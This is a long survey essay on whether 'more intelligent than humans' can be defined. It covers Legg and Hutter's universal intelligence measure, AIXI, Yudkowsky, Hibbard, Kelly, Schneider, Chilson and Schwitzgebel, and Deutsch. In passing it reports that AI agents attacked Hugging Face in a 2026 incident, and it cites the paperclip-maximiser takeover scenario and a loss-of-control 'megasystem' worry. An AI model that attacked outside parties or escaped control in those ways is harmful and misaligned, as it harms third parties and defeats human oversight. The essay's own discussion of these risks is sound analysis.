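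If AIXI uses this machine, it follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. It never discovers that there is no hell, because the dangerous environment looks exactly like a normal one until AIXI disobeys. In one example, the policy correctly predicts only one binary digit in three, so AIXI does too, though it could get half right by tossing a coin.

An AIXI built on a bad machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary one. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is also a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", though Legg and Hutter had listed objectivity among its virtues in 2007. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a case in which a bad choice of machine stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI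 with limited computing time and program length, from taking any action.

Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural, but point out that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" that we could use to choose a better one. Markus Müller tried to rank universal computers by how easily they can imitate one another, but the probabilities he needed turned out not to exist. We could require a short translator to and from some ordinary machine, but then we would have to choose the ordinary machine. This rule also might not exclude the bad machines, because the translators can be quite short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing.

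Another response is to make AIXI explore more. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true, can reduce the damage from a bad starting point. But this changes only the agent, so the measure remains as subjective as before. Exploration can also be dangerous. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that eventually does well on average whichever machine is chosen, but only by trying actions that, by its own estimate, are probably very harmful.

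One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Ranking agents by dominance would avoid the need for weights, and it would put a generalist that earned 0.95 for both patterns and mazes above everyone in the table. But Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, so even a superintelligence would not rank above a program that always presses the same button. Wherever two agents first act differently, we can construct an environment that rewards one choice forever and punishes the other.

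These proofs show that bad machines exist, but not that ordinary ones would produce different rankings of real systems. Measures based on two common programming languages might well rank two AIs in the same order, especially if one AI is better at almost everything. But they might not, and the theory gives no way to choose between the rankings.

### Which environments should count

Goldfeder and colleagues used the "no free lunch" theorem to argue against general intelligence, and others have used it against Legg and Hutter. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known versions in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Suppose an agent has seen the digits 0, 0, 0 and must predict whether the next will be 0 or 1. If every possible continuation is equally likely, the next digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, so an agent that has noticed the pattern does no better than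 one that tosses a coin. Wolpert and Macready similarly proved that all search methods that never try the same option twice perform equally well on average when every possible problem is given equal weight.

Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure because they do not weight all environments equally. This is correct, but it means AIXI's advantage over a coin-tosser depends on the weights, so the weights need a justification.

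The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging intelligence by performance in many environments, but object to the appeal to Occam's razor. They argue that "simplicity" is vague, that people interpret it very differently, and that superintelligent machines might disagree about it too. They also know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true, since the universe contains cells, computers and nations as well as simple particles. They accept that simple algorithms can be preferable in machine learning for practical reasons, but these reasons do not show that the world is simple. When several plausible hypotheses fit the evidence, they suggest that scientists could report what each one predicts instead of choosing the simplest.

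Kolmogorov complexity is exact, but only after we choose a reference machine. AIXI keeps every hypothesis that is consistent with its observations and gives some of them more weight than others.

It is harder to say whether favouring simplicity is correct. There is a mathematical reason to do so to some extent. The weights must add up to a finite total, and there are only finitely many programs of any given length, so the weights must shrink towards zero as programs get longer. But this constrains the weights only in the limit. A billion-bit environment could still have more weight than a ten-bit one, and every task we will ever care about might be simple enough that the argument doesn't affect it.

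A defender could instead treat the weights as an examiner's marking scheme, with no claim about which worlds are likely. One of Legg and Hutter's examples suggests why this might be attractive. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. You get the note if you answer yes and lose it if you answer no. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent person will have learnt to say yes, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes that time. Someone who has failed to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still think yes is the more intelligent answer, because we should expect it to succeed given what the person knows. A marking scheme can reward this kind of reasoning, but people have to choose the scheme, so a high score need not mean that an agent would succeed in our world.

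Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, extends the problem to every claim that a system is generally intelligent. He argues that such claims are undefined until we specify the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. If AGI means being able to solve any problem, an AGI would have to solve problems that no program can solve. If we leave those out, the definition depends entirely on which problems we keep. He also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI, and that no computer program can correctly determine, for every system, whether it is an AGI.

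The Legg-Hutter measure meets most of Majumdar's requirements, because it specifies the environments, their weights and the scoring. Legg and Hutter deliberately set no limit on resources, because they think an agent's intelligence does not depend on how efficiently it gets its results. Small changes in the mix of tasks affect a score much less than a yes-or-no label. If a tester replaces 1% of the tasks, an average score between 0 and 1 changes by at most 0.01, but even that could move a system below a pass mark and so change its label. This is a good reason to treat superintelligence as a matter of degree, though doing so means accepting that a system is general only with respect to a particular mix of tasks.

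We could settle the mix of tasks by favoring those that matter to people. Genewein and colleagues consider either excluding all other tasks or giving them less weight. Excluding them would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. Giving them less weight would keep every environment but use a reference machine on which the relevant ones are simpler and so count for more. Either way, agents would no longer get much credit for success in strange environments that nobody cares about.

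Restricting the measure to a list of tasks that people care about also makes it possible again for one system to dominate another, meaning that it does at least as well on every task. Leike and Hutter's proof needs environments designed to punish particular choices, and most of these would not be on the list.

If people choose the tasks, the measure is no longer independent of humans, even though nobody needs to know how well a human does on them. A system could still score far above every person, but its score would depend on what people value. In 1900, for example, nobody would have included designing computer chips among the tasks. A machine that excelled at tasks nobody had thought of wanting done might appear no more intelligent than a human.

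### Incomputability and computational dualism

Even with a fixed reference machine, nobody can calculate Υ exactly. K is the length of the shortest program that generates an environment, so to find it we would have to know that no shorter program generates the same environment. Some shorter programs may run for a very long time, and there is no general method for determining whether they will ever stop. AIXI is also incomputable.

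Legg and Hutter defend their definition by comparing it with the mathematical definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no regularity that would let us describe it more briefly. Nobody can test for every regularity, so in practice statisticians test for many common ones. If we defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, if we defined intelligence as success on a fixed test, someone could build a system that was good only at that test.

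A practical test could generate environments from random programs, try the agent in each, and give more weight to its results on shorter programs. It could also replace K with a measure that depends on running time, such as Leonid Levin's Kt, which is computable because it adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. The C-test, by José Hernández-Orallo, uses Kt to grade puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. One puzzle, with a complexity of 12, is to find the next letter in a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because two sequences alternate, one going forwards two letters at a time and the other backwards one at a time. Legg and Hutter report that the test gave intuitively reasonable results with people, but it tests only prediction, not the ability to act.

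*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) addresses how to approximate the full measure. It describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which means that estimates can get closer to the true value without our ever knowing how close they are. Any score from a practical test therefore depends on the programming language, the sample of environments and the time limit, so two careful testers could get different results for the same agent.

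AIXI's incomputability is less of a problem for the idea of a scale. Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. One way is to store a table of what AIXI would do for a long time and ignore everything after that. Nobody could write such a table in practice, and it may seem odd to call a table intelligent. But Legg and Hutter do not mind whether a system uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it does well in a huge range of environments.

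Michael Timothy Bennett makes a deeper objection in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024). He argues that theories of intelligent software separate programs from hardware much as Descartes separated the mind from the body. What a program does depends on the machine that interprets it, so a program on its own has no behaviour, intelligent or otherwise. Leike and Hutter's result fits this argument, since a different machine can make a supposedly perfect agent behave stupidly. Bennett proposes treating the agent as part of its environment and defining intelligence in terms of the ability to generalise and adapt. He claims that this leads to objective upper limits on intelligent behaviour, and that AGI will be safer but more limited than others have theorised.

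This criticism of the measure is only partly right. Υ scores what an agent does, and the agent can be a complete robot or a person. If new hardware changes a robot's behaviour, the result is a different agent with its own score. But Bennett is right about the weights, because they depend on a reference machine and no fact about the world determines which machine to use.

He is also right that AIXI is not part of the world it acts on. Its hypotheses cover only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable, so they cannot include a world that contains itself or another AIXI. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe a 2025 extension of the theory in which agents can reason about environments that contain other universal agents. AIXI is still a mathematical limit, though, and no physical system could reach that end of the scale.

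### Examples, outcomes and growth rates

Some measures other than Legg and Hutter's formula also avoid comparison with people. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, argues that environments and rewards are an awkward way to describe systems such as image generators, and defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more of them. A system passes if a chosen set of judges cannot tell the new examples from the originals within some margin of error. The judges can be programs, so the test need not involve humans. But Ng points out that judges cannot verify differences finer than they can detect. The test therefore cannot measure improvements in a system's work that are beyond the judges' ability to recognise.

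Yudkowsky suggested measuring the results of intelligence in his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. His measure uses the fraction of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high in the system's preferences as the one it achieved. The system's optimisation power in bits is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach that fraction. A fraction of one half gives 1 bit, a quarter gives 2, and a thousandth gives about 10.

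Suppose a delivery company wants the shortest route that visits ten addresses. There are 3,628,800 possible orders. If a program finds the fourth-shortest route, only four orders are at least as good, so it scores about 19.8 bits. The best possible route would score about 21.8. A driver who finds a route in the best thousandth scores about 10 bits. These scores allow a comparison of the program with the driver without using a human as the standard.

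The score depends on which outcomes we count. If we also include lists of ten stops that repeat some addresses and miss others, the total rises to ten billion, and the extra lists are all worse because somebody does not get a parcel. The program's route is the same as before, but its score rises to about 31.2 bits. Choosing the set of outcomes, and how much each one counts, raises much the same problem as choosing a reference machine.

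We also need to know what the system prefers. If we infer its preferences only from what happens, a stone that rolls into a ditch counts as an excellent optimiser, because we can say that it preferred to end up exactly there. Luck can also produce a high score without intelligence. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in 16 million achieves about 24 bits, more than the delivery program. Yudkowsky's fuller account therefore requires a system to achieve good outcomes efficiently and across many domains. This excludes the lottery winner, but we again have to decide how to combine the domains.

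Bill Hibbard proposed his measure in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), partly in response to Legg and Hutter. He objected that their formula gives more credit for success in easy environments than in difficult ones. This is not always true, because an environment can be both simple and hard, like the one with the prime numbers. Hibbard's alternative is unusual in that no agent can rank highest.

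Hibbard's measure uses a game between two programs, a predictor and an evader. In each round, both choose 0 or 1, and the predictor tries to match the evader. Each can see all the previous rounds. The predictor wins if there is some point after which it always matches. A predictor ranks higher if it can beat all evaders under a looser limit on how fast their computing time grows as the game goes on. For example, a predictor that beats all evaders whose computing time doubles every round ranks above one that beats only those whose time grows in proportion to the square of the number of rounds.

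No predictor can beat every evader. Given any predictor, we can write an evader that runs a copy of it and chooses the opposite of what the copy predicts. This takes the evader slightly longer than the predictor. But for any computable limit on computing time, there is a predictor that beats every evader that stays within it. This predictor goes through the possible evader programs in order, using each one to make its predictions until one is wrong, then moving on to the next. Eventually it reaches a program that behaves exactly like its opponent. So for every computable predictor, there is a better one.

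On this measure, an agent could be far more intelligent than another without being any closer to a limit. But the size of the difference is hard to express. Hibbard numbered the levels using a chosen list of growth rates, and a different list would give different numbers. Samuel Alexander and Hibbard acknowledged in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) that this choice was somewhat arbitrary, and explored others. Some growth rates also cannot be ranked against each other, because two functions can keep overtaking each other forever.

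The original game also ignores how long the predictor takes to start winning. A predictor that loses for a trillion rounds and then always wins gets the same credit as one that wins from the start. Hibbard's version for machines with finite memory takes the number of rounds into account. This matters if we want to include people, because nobody lives long enough to show that they would keep winning forever.

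## Alien and strange minds as an alternative to "more intelligent"

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence without reference to humans, but their definition still ranks every agent on a single scale. Other writers would give up the scale too, because they expect advanced machines to differ from us in kind. Asking whether such a machine is more intelligent than a person would then be a little like asking whether a bat's hearing is better than an eagle's sight.

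### The space of possible minds

This approach owes much to "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", a 1984 paper by the British philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman. As Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman wanted discussions of the mind to take account of research on animals and computers. According to Mind Matters' *AI expert* (2022), he grouped humans, animals and machines together as "behaving systems" and denied that there is "one major boundary" between things with minds and things without. He expected many discontinuities between minds rather than a smooth continuum, according to Yampolskiy (2014) in *The Universe of Minds*.

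Sloman later described a space of possible designs and a space of "niches", the sets of requirements that a design may have to meet. He thought that comparing two designs for the same niche would usually reveal trade-offs and seldom show that one was simply better. For example, a guide dog and a satnav can both help a blind person cross a town, but the dog will steer around an open manhole and the satnav has the street names.

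Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, has done much to spread the idea. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) covers extraterrestrials, every kind of AI we might build, and creatures that could have evolved but never did. He mainly asks which of these minds would be conscious. Shanahan (2024) allows for "conscious exotica", conscious beings extremely unlike us, and points out that the less a being resembles a human, the harder it is to decide whether it is conscious. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) considers chatbots built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and have no bodies. He places them at the edge of a region he calls the "void of inscrutability".

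Describing minds as points in a space does not rule out ranking them by intelligence. Places on a map lie in many directions but can still be ranked by altitude, and minds might have a level of intelligence in the same way. Shanahan himself still writes of a "sufficiently high level of intelligence" when he asks which minds are conscious. Showing that minds have no such level would take a further argument.

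### Kelly's case against the ladder

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay in The Technium, *Wired*'s founding executive editor Kevin Kelly objects to treating intelligence like loudness, as a single quantity that rises from small animals to geniuses and beyond. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. He says we have no scientific evidence for any such order, because each animal combines many kinds of thinking, some strong and some weak. By his account, a squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a "meaningless concept".

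He argues partly by analogy with evolution. Biologists no longer picture a ladder with humans at the top, because every living species has come through the same three billion years of successful reproduction, so bacteria are as highly evolved as we are. This is true, but equally evolved species can still differ greatly in intelligence. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried an acorn, which is beyond any bacterium.

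Kelly's argument from trade-offs is more substantial. Engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so he expects a mind that does everything to do worse than specialists at each task. He thinks we will build hundreds of new kinds of mind, most of them suited to particular jobs. He compares them to aeroplanes, which inventors first tried to build with flapping wings but got to work with propellers and a fixed wing, a way of flying that no animal uses. He calls AI an "alien intelligence" in this sense, thinks its main benefit is that it is alien, and predicts that the new minds will be "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

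*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, argues that the trade-offs limiting human thought need not limit an artificial superintelligence. A trade-off restricts what a designer can do with fixed resources. Suppose a brain has 10 units to divide between memory and planning. A machine with 100 units could put 50 into each and beat every possible brain at both. A second machine that put all 100 into planning would beat the first at planning, as Kelly says, but both machines would still plan better than any person.

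*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that "more intelligent" can have a meaning even if intelligence has many dimensions. Its example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. The post's author is worse at all of them than any major-league centre fielder, so the major leaguer is clearly better at the position, however the skills are weighted. In the same way, one mind could be more intelligent than another by being ahead on every dimension. This is called dominance, and it can hold across a limited list of skills even though it never holds across all computable environments.

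A reader commented on the post that we know the component skills of playing centre field much better than those of intelligence. The objection has some force, since adding the ability to remember where acorns are buried to the list of skills may mean that no human dominates a squirrel. But it shows only that dominance is hard to establish, which is a much weaker conclusion than Kelly's.

Kelly also relies on the idea he rejects, that one mind can be greater than another. His 2017 essay lists 26 possible minds, several of which can imagine or create a "greater mind". In an earlier post on his blog, The Technium, he imagined landing on another planet and asked how we would measure intelligences there that were greater than ours. He ends the 2017 essay by granting that he could be wrong and that researchers might yet discover a universal metric for intelligence.

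### Savant systems and the Global Brain

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) applies the idea of uneven abilities to existing AI. She starts from what she calls the Standard View, that AI will first match a normal human at cognitive tasks and then quickly improve itself into a superintelligence. She calls the first stage "strict AGI" and thinks AI may never pass through it.

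Schneider argues that chatbots are already far ahead of us in some ways and behind in others. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also make things up and tend to tell users what they want to hear. She calls them "savant systems". Even if engineers fixed every fault, such a system would not behave like a normal human, because nobody would slow it down just to fit the definition of human-level intelligence. It could therefore become superintelligent without ever having been human-level in the strict sense. Schneider uses "hyperintelligence" to cover both savant systems and superintelligence, and concludes that it is already here.

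Schneider's account changes the expected route to superintelligence but not the definition. She still defines superintelligence as outsmarting humans in every way possible, which is stricter than Bostrom's "virtually all domains". Her broader category, hyperintelligence, is very easy to qualify for, because a system needs only one ability beyond the normal human range to count as a savant. We could therefore know that a system is hyperintelligent and still know little about how far its abilities extend.

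Schneider's second idea, the Global Brain Argument, is less like anything on the usual scale of intelligence. She argues that hyperintelligent AIs will become part of a planetary network of search engines, apps and devices, and that people will be part of it too, even without brain implants. Someone who scrolls through social media sends data to an algorithm and receives posts chosen to keep them scrolling, and Schneider thinks this exchange is enough to make the person a "node", or working part, of the system. The network would be a complex adaptive system, meaning that its parts keep adjusting to one another without complete central control, as in an economy. It might pursue goals of its own, or an organisation might control it.

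Schneider thinks such a network may already exist, but that we cannot easily tell because it could have hidden capacities. Her definition adds to the uncertainty because it requires a "significant amount" of internet content and "many" of the brain's capacities, which are vague terms that are hard to test. She also describes a "network identification problem", in which even specialists may be unable to say where an AI network begins and ends because one app can belong to several networks at once. This makes any ranking of minds difficult, because testers have to know what they are testing before they can score it.

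### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept and extend Schneider's criticism of the Standard View. They criticize the "linear model", the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Narrow AI ranks low, AGI at about the human level and superintelligence above it. The model concerns order, not speed, but forecasts of explosive growth depend on it because drawing a curve of intelligence rising exponentially over time requires putting intelligence on the vertical axis.

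Someone could accept the linear model and still agree with Schneider that AI may skip strict AGI, because two minds could be equally intelligent overall but have different strengths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that overall intelligence has a well-defined maximum or well-defined intermediate levels.

They call human-level intelligence a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard". It shifts because people treated chess as a peak of human intellect until machines mastered it, and then decided that chess was not enough. A more charitable explanation is that people learned from Deep Blue, which could only play chess, that chess takes less general ability than they had supposed. They replaced a bad test, but what they wanted to test for may have stayed the same.

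The charge of vagueness is that one set of weights might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another set that is about as plausible might give a very different number. This is a serious problem when systems have mixed strengths, like the pattern and maze specialists that swapped ranks when the reference machine changed. It matters less when every plausible set of weights ranks the systems in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept one such case when they say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". A defender of the concept of superintelligence could claim the same kind of agreement for a machine that was far ahead of us at nearly everything.

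The human standard is arguably unprincipled because it favours whatever our species happens to do well. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so they could serve as the standard instead. People learn languages easily but have trouble with abstract logic and can hold very little in working memory. We cannot detect electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation. We also depend on our environment, as language models do, since a person at the bottom of the sea will achieve as little as a language model on a server with no power.

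Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that a definition of intelligence in general should not favour humans without a reason. But people who worry about superintelligence have a reason to focus on human abilities, because they want to know whether a machine could outdo us at the things we do and compete over. Knowing what an ape can do would not help them find out.

These charges reflect a doubt that general intelligence is a single real thing. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to expect this ability to go with skill at word puzzles. A definition of intelligence that includes vision may therefore combine unrelated abilities, while one that excludes it omits a large part of human thought. IQ tests may track something broader in people, but they do not settle the matter. Language models already score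 above the human average, and nobody takes this as proof that they can do everything an average person can. Later evidence on how abilities correlate could strengthen or weaken the doubt.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. Their wording is close to Legg and Hutter's, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any formula for combining results across goals and environments would be arbitrary.

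Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose to describe minds as "familiar" or "strange" instead. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it thinks like us. It is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. A chatbot that passes for a person in conversation is outwardly familiar but may not be inwardly familiar. A dog's mind is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and they consider AI the strangest intelligence we have yet met, because it has a different physical basis, shares no evolutionary history with us, and has goals that its makers chose.

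They would drop the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They also predict that AI will probably remain better than humans at some things and worse at others for as long as it is built differently from us. This prediction does not follow from the rest of their argument. A machine built differently will likely have different weak points from ours, but even its weakest abilities could still be above our level. Computers, for example, multiply numbers very differently from people, yet people are not better at any kind of multiplication. The words "virtually all" in Bostrom's definition also allow for a few exceptions.

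### Baffling errors and superb scores

Their practical advice is about testing and does not depend on that prediction. An "adversarial example" is an input altered to make an AI fail. For example, a researcher can change a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, but an image-recognition program confidently mislabels it. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took such failures as a sign that the programs had built a "Potemkin village", a convincing front with no real grasp of the underlying concepts.

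As Chilson and Schwitzgebel recount, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs respond consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. On this interpretation, the program is responding to a real pattern, even though its error looks absurd to us. People also make mistakes when they see optical illusions, and we don't conclude from this that humans lack general intelligence.

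If intelligence has many dimensions, a program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot but need not be far less intelligent than us, as it would have to be if intelligence were a single quantity. A highly intelligent system might have many such blind spots. Likewise, a superb score on an IQ test, or on any one kind of task, does not show that a system is good at other things. Intelligence also does not guarantee the other traits that accompany it in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that a strange mind could be highly intelligent without being sentient, which matters if sentience is what gives a being moral importance.

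This claim is about what one error shows "on its own". Failures of many different kinds would still be evidence that a system lacked breadth. For some jobs, a single weakness disqualifies a system. For example, a program is unfit to inspect luggage if a smuggler can fool it with an invisible change to the X-ray, however well it does elsewhere.

High test scores can also mislead. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. If so, the available tests are a biased sample of abilities, and a system could get the top score on all of them while performing much worse at unmeasured tasks.

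### Alien goals and alien abilities

People who call AI alien may mean that it has different abilities or that it wants different things. Bostrom and Yudkowsky have long argued that AI could have alien goals, and both still describe some minds as more intelligent than others. In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky draws a map of possible minds with all humans inside one tiny dot. Around the dot is an ellipse of minds that might be much smarter than us but that we would still recognise as people. Far beyond the ellipse are minds too strange for us to recognise that way. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. In his best-known example, a machine with the harmless-sounding goal of making as many paperclips as possible uses up everything on Earth, including people, to make them.

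The two kinds of alienness can occur separately. A machine that reasoned exactly like a talented human engineer but cared only about paperclips would have alien goals and familiar abilities. The image-recognition program is built to label pictures as we would, but it goes about it in a way we find baffling. Evidence that AI has strange abilities is therefore not evidence that it has strange goals, and a mind with a strange goal could still be far more capable than we are.

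*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell considers it a fallacy to describe intelligence "purely", without reference to an agent's limits, strategies and goals. Human learning, for example, depends on curiosity, on watching where other people look, and on wanting to cooperate and imitate. A mind with very different goals would therefore plausibly learn different skills. We could still compare the results, for example by testing whether a machine with no interest in cooperation designs better bridges than any human team.

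AI goals may also be less alien than the orthogonality thesis allows. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) describes a current theory that a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of character, and that further training then selects one of them, a helpful assistant. If this is right, we can describe the assistant's goals in roughly human terms, even when they are bad. On a rival view, the underlying model is itself an agent that only plays the assistant, and its goals could be "alien or inscrutable".

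Pachocki uses "alien" in both senses. He says that machine intelligence is "not directly comparable" to ours, and that we cannot assume it will extend human principles to new situations as a person would. His example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. He also writes of machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves", so he evidently thinks a machine can be both alien and more intelligent than us.

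### What changes if minds are strange

The two ways of thinking disagree least about whether minds can be ranked. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is one correct ranking of all minds, but the usual argument about superintelligence does not require one. It requires only that some machines could be far ahead of people at the things that matter in a conflict.

They differ more over the source of the danger. In the standard account, a single system outthinks us and we lose control of it. Schneider adds a danger that requires no such system. Competing companies build AIs that interact across the internet, and the whole network may behave in ways nobody intended, as a flock moves in ways nobody could predict by studying one bird. She calls this the "megasystem control problem". Making each AI safe would not solve it, and no single company or government could solve it either, because none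 controls the whole network.

The strangeness of AI minds is not a reason to think a takeover by superhuman AI unlikely, though Kelly treats it as one. As Pachocki points out, an AI does not have to surpass every human ability to be very dangerous, only enough of them. He says that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and such a model would be a threat even if it sometimes mistook strawberries for poodles. Kelly's better reason for doubt is that thinking alone cannot cure cancer or discover new particles. Someone has to run the experiments, and cells grow at their own pace. But that would slow down any AI, whether strange or simply more intelligent.

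Strangeness also makes prediction harder. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves but can safely predict the result. By the usual argument, we likewise could not foresee a superintelligence's methods but should expect it to get what it wants. With a strange mind, even predicting the result is unreliable, because the mind may do brilliantly at one stage of a plan and fail at another that looks easy. Some people may find this comforting, but it also makes it hard to know when a system has become dangerous. Pachocki says it is getting harder to tell exactly how capable OpenAI's models are.

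This affects what we should treat as a warning. On the linear model, AI passes through a human level on its way up, so an AI that seemed roughly human would be a sign that superintelligence might be next. Schneider expects no such stage, and fears that people who wait for one will be caught off guard. They would do better to track dangerous abilities one by one. The two views also imply different forecasts that people can check. Bostrom's definition will come to describe AI systems well if they lose their subhuman weaknesses as they improve, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel's description will be more accurate if new weaknesses keep turning up in otherwise superhuman systems.

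### Alien compared with what?

"Alien" and "strange" also need definitions, because a mind can be strange only to somebody. Two copies of the same AI would find each other familiar. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that their terms take humans as the standard, and that we should specify which humans. A person in an industrial society will find a neighbour's way of thinking more familiar than a hunter-gatherer's. These terms therefore also require a comparison group, and it is harder to avoid choosing one here than when defining intelligence. Nobody could define "alien" without mentioning people, as Legg and Hutter did for intelligence.

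Calling a mind alien also requires saying what differs about it. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish unfamiliar abilities, unfamiliar goals, and ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can understand once they hear them. They add a fourth possibility, that an AI might use concepts for which humans have no adequate counterpart, though whether any thought is closed to us is a separate question. A difference in concepts does not by itself make a mind alien. For example, Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and English speakers have no trouble learning the distinction.

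Measuring the difference raises the problem of weights again. Suppose a human scores 50 each in language, vision and arithmetic, all on interval scales. We could measure a machine's strangeness by adding up how far its scores are from the human's. Or we could first subtract each mind's average from its scores, so that we compare only the pattern of strengths.

| | Language | Vision | Arithmetic | Difference in scores | Difference in pattern |
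|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| System A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 120 | 0 |
| System B | 70 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |

System A is the stranger of the two systems by the first measure, but not strange at all by the second. It is also the only one that clearly counts as more intelligent than the human. Defining "strange" as something other than "far above us" therefore requires the second measure or a similar one.

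Chilson and Schwitzgebel's ranking of AI as stranger than an octopus raises the same difficulty. Like us, an octopus has a body, looks for food, and mates. None of this is true of a chatbot, but it can discuss a novel or explain a tax form. To call the chatbot stranger overall, we have to give more weight to bodies and origins than to conversation. That may be reasonable, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject rankings of intelligence because they depend on this kind of choice.

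Comparing the insides of AI systems still requires choosing a measure of similarity. Pierucci and colleagues describe a dispute about whether separately trained AI models come to represent the world in the same way. Some researchers reported that models were converging on a shared representation as they became more capable. Others corrected the similarity measures for model size and found much weaker evidence of overall convergence. The models still represented the same things as close neighbours, so they look much more alike on that measure than on measures of overall similarity.

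## The view that nothing stands above human intelligence except speed, memory and tools

Deutsch thinks there is no higher kind of thinking than ours, whereas writers who call AI strange expect it to think in ways that we do not. He argues that machines may think faster and remember more, but people can use equipment to gain speed and memory too, and could then understand anything the machines could. Other sceptics reach a similar conclusion by arguing that human ability already lies mostly in tools, institutions and shared knowledge, so it makes little sense to compare a machine with a human brain without them.

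### Deutsch's universality claim

Deutsch made his case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), partly in reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch's answer appears in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book. If we lack only speed or memory, he says, computers can help us, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means that no equipment could ever help, he is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

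Deutsch uses "explanation" to mean more than a correct prediction. According to *Book Review*, a summary of the book, a good explanation accounts for what we observe and is hard to vary. The Greeks explained winter by saying that the goddess Persephone spends part of each year in the underworld, but another goddess with another grievance would have done just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is harder to vary as an explanation, because a different tilt would give the wrong seasons.

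Deutsch sets out the part of the argument about hardware in Patel's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview. Together with the book, it gives roughly this argument:

1. The human brain is a universal computer. Apart from limits of speed and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. People can overcome those limits with extra equipment, including whatever equipment makes another mind faster.
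3. So people can run any program that any other mind can run.
4. Understanding an explanation consists in running a program of some kind.
5. The human mind, starting from what it already knows, can discover or learn every program of that kind.
6. So a person with enough equipment can understand anything that any mind can understand.

Computability theory supports the first premise, since a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program by hand, one step at a time. The fourth premise assumes that nothing in a brain does more than a computer could. Deutsch told Patel that if someone were born without the part of the brain needed for love, an artificial device could work out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust so that the person could feel love.

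But the theory does not establish the fifth premise, that the human mind can discover or learn every explanation. Turing's proof that a universal machine can run any program someone gives it does not show that a machine already running one program will ever come up with another. A laptop that runs only a chess program, with no way to install another, has universal hardware but will never write a letter. If the mind is a program running on the brain, we cannot infer from the brain's universality which explanations the mind can discover or learn.

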